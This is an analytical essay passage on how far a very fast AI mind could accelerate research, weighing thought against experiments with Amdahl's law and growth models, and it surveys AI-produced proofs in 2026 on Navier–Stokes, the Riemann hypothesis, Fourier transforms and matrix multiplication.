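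The computational physicist titotal, in *could a superintelligence deduce*, replies that almost none of those bits would be useful. A film of a falling apple fits many theories simpler than Newton's, such as that the camera is in an accelerating rocket. To discover that masses attract each other, the machine would have to see two apples move together. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move just over a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about a tenth of this, apparently because of a slip, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls it. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in 1798 by building a special balance with huge lead balls and shielding it from the air.

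titotal is right about the apple. But a fast mind that started with a library would have Cavendish's results and a great deal more. What matters then is how many discoveries people could already make from published data. There have been some in the past, such as Einstein's explanation of the drift in Mercury's orbit. Nobody knows how many remain, because people usually notice that the evidence was sufficient only after someone has found the answer.

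Yudkowsky's essay *Einstein's Speed* explains how Einstein found his law of gravity with so little data. Einstein studied the known laws of physics, worked out what kind of laws they were, and looked for a law of gravity of the same kind. This ruled out most possible equations before he compared any of them with the motions of the planets.

Yudkowsky first wrote that Einstein had made no mistakes that took further evidence to correct. A commenter pointed out that Einstein abandoned his 1913 theory partly because it gave the wrong figure for Mercury's orbit, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Even general relativity, a famous example of pure reasoning, therefore needed a measurement, though an old one. Yudkowsky also warns that historians remember the people who reasoned from little evidence and were right. Kepler's theory of the five solids was a similar attempt that failed.

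### Steps that thinking cannot speed up

In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly uses the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody, however clever, could work out how cells age by reading all the existing research, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Getting them requires experiments on living cells, which take days, months or years to give results. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. People can run a simulated cell at any speed, but they have to check it against real cells, which cannot be sped up in the same way. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, possibly by a lot, but denies that it will bring instant discoveries.

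A formula that the computer architect Gene Amdahl's work inspired in 1967 shows how much the slow steps matter. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose thinking takes up 90% of the time on a research project and becomes 1,000 times faster, while the rest of the work takes as long as before. The speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), so the project goes about 9.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times faster.

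| Share of the time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | If 1,000 times faster | If infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

The result depends mostly on what share of their time people spend thinking. Yudkowsky thinks the share is usually large. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, but most laboratories close at night. He infers that progress in most fields is limited by researchers rather than by equipment. The night closures are reasonable evidence that equipment is not scarce, but they don't show that researchers rarely wait for results. For example, a biologist whose cells need a week to grow can go home at night without delaying the experiment.

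### Fewer and better experiments

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, accepts that the need for experiments would limit an AI, but argues that a good thinker can replace many of them with thought. Such a thinker might find the answer in old data, use a quicker test, run many tests at once, or build something that works whichever theory is true. Engineers usually test software constantly because testing is cheap, but they think for years before launching a space probe.

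Amdahl's formula treats the slow part as fixed. If better thinking also cuts the time spent on experiments by a factor of e, it becomes

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f)/e + f/s).

If thinking takes 90% of the time (f = 0.9) and becomes 1,000 times faster (s = 1,000), the overall speed-up is about 9.9. Also cutting the time spent on experiments tenfold (e = 10) would raise it to about 92, while making thought a million times faster with the same experiments would raise it only to 10. A fast mind would therefore do best to use most of its extra thinking to avoid experiments.

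How much a fast mind could gain depends on the problem. Suppose a chemist has 1,000 samples, knows that exactly one is active, and has a test that takes a week. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 500 weeks on average. Testing a mixture of half the samples rules out half of them, so repeating this with the remaining samples finds the active one in ten weeks. A cleverer chemist numbers the samples in binary and prepares ten mixtures, one for each digit, each containing the samples with a 1 in that place. Testing all ten mixtures at once gives the active sample's number after one week.

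The chemist has cut 500 weeks to one by thinking, but more thought won't remove the last week unless the chemist can predict the answer. Ten yes/no tests are the minimum, because nine could distinguish only 512 samples. The method fails if the samples react with one another or the test is unreliable. The saving in real research is probably smaller, since scientists often don't have a complete list of possible answers.

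If Anyone Builds It also cites the Human Genome Project. Researchers expected it to take 15 years and finished two years early. They mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better equipment and methods. This shows how much people can speed up an experimental process by working on its slowest parts. But the project still took 13 years, so it is weak evidence that a bottleneck will soon disappear.

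Protein structure prediction is a better test. In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that if a machine could predict a protein's shape by computation alone, tiny molecular machines would probably follow very soon, because laboratories already make proteins to order. Kelly had mocked a similar scenario. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million structures, so computation solved much of the problem. However, AlphaFold was trained on structures that experimenters had measured over about 50 years, and the molecular machines have not followed. Yudkowsky's prediction has not really failed, because it was about a superintelligence, which AlphaFold is not, but solving one hard step evidently did not make the remaining ones easy.

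Some questions are hard to answer by thinking alone because small errors grow. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) discusses an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that beyond some point in the future, extra computing power no longer improves a forecast. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, for example, forecasting 20 days further ahead requires measurements 1,024 times as precise. The paper responds that people may be far from this limit. In one forecasting tournament, the best participants predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

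The same paper stresses that people become experts only if they find out whether they were right. Chess players and test pilots improve with experience, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists often do not. A fast mind could get centuries of practice in a few months where feedback comes quickly, but elsewhere it might just repeat its mistakes more often.

### Intelligence outside the brain

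In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet says Good's argument is wrong about what intelligence is. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces the essay's summary. Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in tools, institutions and culture, and that people's surroundings limit their achievements more than their brains do. He adds that civilisation has long been improving itself without an intelligence explosion. On this view, a better brain alone would gain little, much as Franklin's officers on King William Island gained little from their education.

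In his reply, published by MIRI (2017), the research institute where he works, Yudkowsky argues that human intelligence would look like a superpower to a chimpanzee. A chimpanzee raised among people also has their civilisation around it but can't do much with it, so the brain must matter as well.

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky finds it unlikely that a species as young as humans has already crossed every threshold, so there are probably more beyond the one that let humans share abstract knowledge. This is a reason to expect gains from a better mind, but not from a fast one, which by definition has only a human kind of ability and would gain mainly by having time to read more.

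The economist Robin Hanson disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about how concentrated the gains would be. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their arguments ("foom" is a nickname for a very sudden rise in an AI's ability). Hanson holds that progress consists mostly of many small innovations spread across the economy, so no single inventor or machine contributes more than a tiny share. If the world has about ten million researchers, a mind that does the work of 8,400 of them adds less than 0.1% to their combined work.

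That mind could still dominate a small field. On a problem with 100 specialists, it would do 84 times as much thinking as all of them together. Hanson's argument is therefore strong for the economy as a whole but weak for a single theorem. He still expects fast growth. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted in 1998 that an economy with machine workers would double in size every month to a year, whereas the world economy now takes more than 20 years to double.

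### Bottlenecks in models of growth

In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built bottlenecks into a model of economic growth. Its main assumption is that having more of one thing only partly makes up for having less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). In a simplified version with two equally important inputs, thinking T and experiments E,

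research output = (½T^r + ½E^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

If σ is 1, output is instead the square root of T × E. The table shows what happens if thinking increases but the number of experiments stays the same.

| σ | Output with 1,000 times as much thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 2 | 266 times | no limit |

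The first row matches Amdahl's law when thinking takes half the time. In the other rows, researchers can partly replace experiments with thought, and the gain is larger. The gain has a ceiling only if σ is below 1.

Aghion and his co-authors argue that σ is probably below 1 for the economy as a whole. Farming and manufacturing became much more productive, yet their share of the economy shrank while the share of slower-improving services grew. They also show that the ceiling disappears if machines can do every essential task. New ideas then raise output, which pays for more machines, which produce more ideas, and growth can keep accelerating.

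In later work, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links". If σ is 0.5 and a task accounts for 2% of costs, making it infinitely productive raises total output by only about 2%. But nobody knows σ for research. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers and computing power replace each other at AI companies, and got opposite answers from two plausible versions of their model.

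*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a much more optimistic estimate of the pace. To fit a century of technological progress into a decade, research effort would have to grow more than tenfold, because researchers duplicate one another's work and discoveries get harder. Using a version of the idea production equation, Forethought estimates that effort would have to grow 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. It raises this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. On its cautious assumptions, the research effort of AI systems would grow about ten-million-fold, far more than needed, in the decade after they matched human researchers.

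The weak point in Forethought's figure is its allowance for experiments. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, and Amdahl's law rules that out if more than a tenth of the time goes on steps that nobody can shorten or skip. If σ is below 1, extra thinking stops helping at some point, whether it grows 10,000-fold or ten-million-fold. The figure therefore depends on the assumption that thought can largely replace experiments, which Kelly and the growth economists dispute.

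Forethought answers that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could offset a lack of any progress in medicine. This depends on how one weighs the fields, and advances in mathematics would not replace the drugs patients need. Forethought's argument about investment is more convincing. If thinking becomes abundant and experiments limit progress, people and AI systems have a strong reason to build more laboratories and robots, which raises E. Yudkowsky makes the same point but concedes that building instruments takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm.

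### Whether one mind can replace a varied group

These models treat thinking as a quantity, as if one researcher's ideas could replace another's. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that variety among problem solvers can matter more than their ability. In their simulation, 2,000 points arranged in a circle each have a random score, and each solver has three different step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with steps of 2, 5 and 11 checks the points that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher score, and stops when none of its steps leads to one. The solvers in a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. Groups of ten random solvers did slightly better on average than groups of the ten best solvers, which tended to have similar steps and so got stuck in the same places.

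Hong and Page also proved that a large enough random group of solvers almost certainly beats an equally large group of the best performers, if the best performers are chosen from a big enough pool. They assumed, among other things, that no solver always finds the best solution, but that whenever a solution isn't the best, at least one solver can improve it.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that this is trivial. In a huge pool, the best performers are all copies of the single best solver, which sometimes gets stuck short of the best solution. A large random group contains every kind of solver, so by assumption it always reaches the best solution. Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the value of randomness rather than diversity.

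Thompson is right that the theorem has very little bearing on real teams, which can't count on having a member who can improve any imperfect answer. The simulation is more useful, because it shows how able people with the same methods can fail together. But its landscape is random, so a method that works well in one place may be no use in another. In 2019 Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and their colleagues found that groups of the best performers could do better on smoother landscapes, where skill carries over better.

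Hong and Page's solvers work one after another, so a single mind that knew all ten sets of steps could use them in turn and get the same result. The group's advantage in the simulation comes from having different methods, however many minds hold them. A fast mind would have plenty of time to try different methods, but it would first have to think of them.

Independent searches of the three-digit landscape rarely all failed, but one mind may make the same mistake in every attempt at a problem. If solving 20% of problems requires questioning an idea that the mind never questions, it will fail on those problems however many attempts it makes. Adding a second mind that independently fails on 20% of problems would reduce the share that neither can solve to 4%.

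People acquire different blind spots by growing up in different places, studying under different teachers and working with different materials. A single fast mind could imitate some of this variety by starting from unusual assumptions, or by making copies of itself and training them on different evidence. Enough such copies would form a community that, like a human one, would need to share results and could settle too early on one approach.

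## How AI systems solved long-standing mathematical problems in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI ran a community of about 10,000 copies of one AI model on a question about fluids that had been open for about 90 years, and they answered it in less than four days. By the end of November, AI systems had also proved the Riemann hypothesis and improved on a method for computing Fourier transforms that many people had thought was the best possible. Computers have checked the main proofs line by line, so these theorems are not in doubt. These results are the closest existing test of what a very fast mind could do, although speed was not the systems' only advantage.

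### The human work on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous rather than as separate molecules. The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations have generalised solutions, but he did not prove that they stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

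The institute accepts a proof of any of four statements. Statements A and B hold that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Statements C and D hold that a fluid under some smooth outside force can break down. The force makes a breakdown easier to find, because for each small volume of fluid

outside force = mass × acceleration + pressure gradient − viscous friction.

Anyone can choose a flow that breaks down and use this equation to calculate the force needed to drive it. Usually that force also grows without limit. Proving C or D requires finding a flow in which the terms on the right become enormous but cancel, leaving a smooth force.

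Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the work that led to the solution. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. The fluid had no viscosity, so it obeyed the simpler Euler equations, and the equations appeared to break down. A later proof confirmed the breakdown by bounding every error in the computation, and most specialists adopted similar methods.

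In his 2021 dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a different technique, which needs no computer. It combines infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution by itself, into what he calls an "infinite cascade", which has a singularity. By 2023, he and his doctoral adviser, Diego Córdoba, had used it to construct a singularity in the Euler equations. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, so the result did not meet the Clay conditions.

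Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then tried to make the force smooth with the help of several AI models. They made slow progress for most of a year. By 22 August 2026 they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force.

### Ten thousand agents in 88 hours

OpenAI started work on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had fallen. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove A and B, and others C and D.

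Other agents worked on easier problems. Nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to show that a fluid without viscosity can break down even with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result to build on. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later it used Codex, its coding tool, to collect each group's most useful insights and write new prompts from them. The group that succeeded had received such prompts.

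That group, with about 10,000 agents, proved C and D about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. In the agents' solution, the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex, which spirals inwards and stretches like a strand of spaghetti, spinning faster as it shrinks. Its energy stays finite because energy depends on volume as well as speed. If the volume of the core fell to an eighth each time its speed doubled, for example, its energy would halve each time.

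The Navier–Stokes work took 10,000 agents 88 hours, during which they produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so each agent produced about ten million words. Someone speaking 150 words a minute without a break would need some 1,100 hours to say that much. By this crude measure, each agent was about 12 times as fast as a person talking, so most of OpenAI's advantage over one mathematician came from the number of agents. A single mind would have had to be 10,000 times as fast as one agent to produce as much in the same time.

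The agents seem to have worked independently most of the time. Each sent about three messages an hour and produced about 48,000 tokens per message. Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups kept a wider variety of solutions through similarly limited contact. But OpenAI does not compare the agents' arrangement with any other, so its effect on their results is unknown.

The agents also built on earlier work. Both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on that of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls those two the heroes of the story. The rumour was wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem rather than a Millennium problem, but it helped by persuading OpenAI that the attempt was worthwhile.

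Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method. He also appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from work the pair had done using its models. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before publication, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

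A very fast team solved the Navier–Stokes problem using a central idea it had inherited. The idea's inventors had not managed to solve it in the three years since 2023. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution, according to Understanding AI.

### The Riemann hypothesis: zeros on the line

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The zeros that matter have a real part between 0 and 1, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that their real part is always 1/2.

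The zeros limit how far the frequency of primes can differ from its expected value. If no zero has a real part above θ, the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is wrong by at most about x^θ. For the roughly 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24, the error could be around 10^21, or 5% of the total, if θ = 7/8, but only around 10^12 if θ = 1/2.

One measure of progress on the Riemann hypothesis is the share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros known to lie on the critical line. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that at least a third do, and Brian Conrey raised this to two fifths in 1989, but over the next three decades the figure rose only to 41.6%. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%.

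Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. They did not prove the hypothesis, but while trying they found the new bound and proved it in Lean. The whole effort took 31 million tokens, about 4,000 times fewer than the work on Navier–Stokes.

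Claude built on existing techniques. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced methods for studying the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, but they worked only if the Riemann hypothesis was true. Aryan, followed by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, had recently removed that condition. Claude combined their work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Its new step was to treat the zeros on and off the critical line together, and a fairly simple inequality then gave the result. Anthropic does not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

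Sumner's later messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". Anthropic thinks Claude was sceptical at first partly because its training had taught it how hard open problems are. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* similarly describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got better results from GPT-5.2 by making a problem seem easier than it was. AI systems apparently pick up people's pessimism along with their knowledge, and extra speed would not correct that. But an AI system that fails loses only some computing time, whereas a mathematician who spends ten years on the Riemann hypothesis may ruin a career.

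### From a strip without zeros to the full hypothesis

In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Before then, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human who did this would get an instant Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

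The result is equivalent to a statement about the Möbius function. This function is 1 for a product of an even number of different primes, −1 for an odd number, and 0 if any prime divides the number twice. Its values from 1 to 10 are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to −1. If the full hypothesis is true, the values cancel about as well as coin tosses, so the size of their sum up to x stays below roughly the square root of x. The October proof shows that it stays below roughly x^(7/8).

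According to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), the model replaced one difficult sum with a large family of related sums by multiplying the terms by numbers called sextic residue symbols. It then converted this family into another whose average size mathematicians already knew. Xie classifies the argument's design as a combination of known methods that comes close to being new.

Specialists broadly agree that the proof combines known ideas. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that people had toyed with many of the ingredients but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. A fast mind would help most with mental capacity, since it could try far more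 combinations.

Within weeks other researchers began to improve the result. One paper lowered the boundary from 0.875 to 0.874957, and *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowered it to 0.8748867. Together these steps cover 0.03% of the distance from 0.875 to 0.5, where the boundary must be to prove the full hypothesis.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had developed with Claude and that ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to a wider family of functions. At first glance Keating thought that it used "completely different ingredients" from the October proof. James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. Others have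 since cut the code to 300,000 lines, and one version to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, but few people yet understand the argument.

Human progress had been a poor guide to how close a proof was. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. In March, Tao had said that a proof would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. If the proof turns out to need only such a connection, people could have found it much earlier if anyone had known enough about all the areas involved.

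### A method that looked like the best possible

A Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. For N samples, the direct calculation takes about N² steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a much faster method. (Gauss had used a similar one around 1805, but he didn't publish it and it went almost unnoticed.) Their method splits the samples into even- and odd-numbered ones, transforms each half, and combines the results in about N steps. Splitting the halves repeatedly gives log₂ N rounds of about N steps each. For about a million samples (2^20), this takes about 21 million steps instead of 1.1 trillion.

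Engineers improved this fast Fourier transform only slightly over the next six decades. Cooley and Tukey's method takes about 5N log N additions and multiplications. Others cut the constant from 5 to 4 by 1968, to 3.78 in 2004 and to 3.75 in 2023, but nobody reduced the log N factor.

A 1973 proof by Jacques Morgenstern also seemed to explain why. He considered circuits in which each step multiplies two earlier values by weights no larger than 1 and adds the results. Each step can at most double the volume that the calculation spans, and the full transform expands volume by a factor of N^(N/2), so it needs at least ½N log N steps. The proof does not cover larger weights, but nobody found a way to exploit them.

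In October 2026, OpenAI's model found a method for computing the Fourier transform in very slightly fewer than N log N steps. In November it brought the number of steps arbitrarily close to N times the square root of log N, and proved that no circuit of this type can do better than a constant times that. Kasanmascheff explains both results in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. The faster circuit shares work between outputs, predicts many values with little computation and then corrects the errors. A circuit below the limit could produce only a table of weights that splits into two simple parts, one with few connections and one with few independent patterns. The Fourier transform's table does not split this way. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed looking for such obstacles in 1977.

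For a million samples, log N is 20, and its square root is about 4.5. If the constants were equal, the new method would be about that many times faster than Cooley and Tukey's, whereas theirs was about 50,000 times faster than the direct calculation. The new method's constants are probably much worse, so it may not be faster at any practical size. Cooley and Tukey's method was very good, but people were wrong to think it was the best. They had also kept to small weights, perhaps because those are easier to compute with accurately.

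Multiplying whole numbers has a similar history. Around 1956 Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two N-digit numbers always takes about N² steps, because people had multiplied for thousands of years and would have found a shortcut. The Conversation's *We've found a quicker way to multiply really big numbers* recounts how Anatoly Karatsuba, aged 23, found one in 1960. To multiply 12 by 34, his method calculates 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. The number of tens is 21 − 3 − 8 = 10, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. This takes three multiplications instead of four, so doubling the number of digits triples the work instead of quadrupling it.

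In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen used the fast Fourier transform to multiply large integers much faster still, and conjectured that the true limit was N log N. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached N log N in 2019, and in October 2026 OpenAI's model went very slightly below it. Both times, the fact that generations had failed to improve a method was weak evidence that it had reached a limit.

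### Matrix multiplication

OpenAI's model also settled the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying two square grids of numbers grows with their size. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows, so its exponent is 3. In 1969 Strassen multiplied 2 × 2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. Using his method on smaller and smaller blocks of a large grid lowers the exponent to log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

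By 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.376. Their successors spent 34 years lowering it to 2.371. People had recognised the approach as a local optimum, because Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved in 2015 that a wide class of variations on it could never get below 2.3078.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the improvement to Bob Beamon's 1968 long jump, which beat the world record by 55 centimetres. According to Xie, the proof shows that suitable algorithms must exist but does not construct one. It uses a theory that Strassen introduced in the 1980s.

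In November the model proved that the exponent can't be lower than 9/4 either. Its argument starts from circuits that check a list for repeated items. If matrix multiplication were any faster, one could compress many of these circuits into a single circuit smaller than the minimum size. The exponent is therefore exactly 9/4, and the Lean proof covers calculations with and without division. The result also rules out an exponent of 2, which many researchers had hoped for and the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had announced in September.

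Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed another result in the proof that OpenAI had not mentioned, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. To find the minimum size of the circuits, the model had shown that the number of logic gates needed to check a list grows faster than the list itself. Researchers had wanted a result of that kind since the early 1970s.

### One agent and one prompt

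These results belonged to a much larger set. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, audited the release four days later:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems that OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with published results | 372 |
| Of these, fully solved according to OpenAI | 63% (about 234) |
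| With a complete Lean proof | 42% (about 156) |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 |
| Proofs that needed repairs | 14 |
| Proofs published with their prompts | 10 |

Nearly all the results in OpenAI's October release came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The quasi-Riemann proof was an exception. The release is therefore a better test of what one fast mind can do than the Navier–Stokes result.

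An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most thorough public service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 million to 20 million tokens. A person talking for 40 hours a week would take two weeks to ten months to say that much. Specialists had spent much longer than that on many of these problems, so the amount of thinking is unlikely to explain the model's success. Its knowledge of methods from many fields, and whatever skill it had gained in training, probably mattered more.

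Xie's survey of 38 prominent problems from the release fits this explanation. The pattern that stood out was that the model applied established methods in new settings. For example, it used a 2009 theorem about simple logic circuits to prove a statement about the prime factors of neighbouring numbers. People rarely make such connections because someone who has mastered one of these subjects seldom knows the other, an effect of what Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge.

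Other proofs did contain techniques that Xie could not find in earlier work. One of these proofs concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had tried to prove that no such algorithm exists by using a restricted kind of formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof does not use such a definition, though it does not yet have a Lean version. Xie found no new theory on the scale of the most important ones of the past century. The survey covers only a tenth of the release, and an AI system did the first reading of each proof and compared it with earlier work, so the survey's judgements of novelty are provisional.

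### How far the results generalise

About 234 full solutions from 4,000 problems is a success rate of 6%. The true rate may be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and it had earlier reported solving 45% of a different set. Readers can't work out the rate for most other announcements. In August, OpenAI published ten results that had each cost less than $2,000 to produce, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. According to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the model had failed on other major problems.

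Counting failed attempts can greatly raise the cost of each solution. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team solved 9 of 353 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. If each attempt cost $300, each solution cost nearly $12,000. OpenAI used more than half of the 300 billion tokens in its September effort on problems other than Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that all 300 billion would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. That would pay a mathematician $150,000 a year for 43 years, which is not much for a problem that many specialists had worked on for decades. However, the $6.5 million doesn't include the cost of training the model.

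The choice of problems also suited AI systems. Most of Erdős's problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do comparatively well, and the DeepMind team used only problems that someone had already written in formal logic. People had also stated every problem in the October release precisely and thought it worth proving. An AI system that solves such problems quickly may be much worse at posing them. Some supposed successes repeated earlier results. Barreto and Price thought they had solved Erdős Problem 333 on Christmas Day 2025, but learned a few hours later that Erdős had resolved it himself in 1977.

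How far these results apply outside mathematics depends most on automatic checking, which lets an agent test a result without waiting for an experiment. Lean keeps agents from building on false results, a serious danger when thousands of them share their findings, but it can't show whether a half-finished idea is promising. It also can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to do that themselves.

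## Whether proofs that few people understand add to shared knowledge

A computer can confirm every line of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians can build on the proof's ideas only after someone has worked out what they are. Incremental problem solving depends on people passing on that understanding. If machines prove theorems faster than people can absorb them, the number of known results may grow quickly while the next generation inherits little it can use.

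### What mathematicians want from a proof

*On proof and progress in mathematics* (Thurston, 1993) argues that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, however many theorems they prove. Thurston's example is the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. Thurston thinks the proof caused controversy because people wanted to know why the theorem was true, and that doubts about the result had little to do with it.

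Mathematicians pass on much of their understanding outside their papers. According to Thurston, one specialist can often explain a new theorem to another in minutes, using gestures and pictures, while the written version takes hours or days to read. Papers preserve the formal steps better than the thinking behind them, so people who learn a subject from papers tend to learn its formal methods without its ideas, unless they rediscover them. A Lean file can convey even less of the thinking, because it contains every formal step but need not contain any explanation.

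In the 1970s Thurston worked much faster than everyone else on foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book, and he soon solved many of the main problems. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it because they thought he was using up the problems, though he believed that plenty of good questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent far more time explaining his methods, and that field grew. This is one man's account of two fields that also differed in other ways, but few human careers offer better evidence of how a fast mind might affect its colleagues.

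In September 2026, after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguished between logical and intelligible proofs. A machine can check a logical proof without understanding it. An intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, connect with what they know and use elsewhere. Until recently most proofs were both, because nobody could write a very long valid argument without first seeing why it worked. AI systems can now produce logical proofs that nobody finds intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede concluded that OpenAI had answered the Navier–Stokes question but had not clearly solved the problem.

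They accept that ideas without a complete proof also cause trouble. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised Thurston for announcing a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces without a full proof, which they thought could be "a roadblock rather than an inspiration". Others could not safely rely on the theorem and would get little credit for filling in the details. Thurston wrote his essay in reply.

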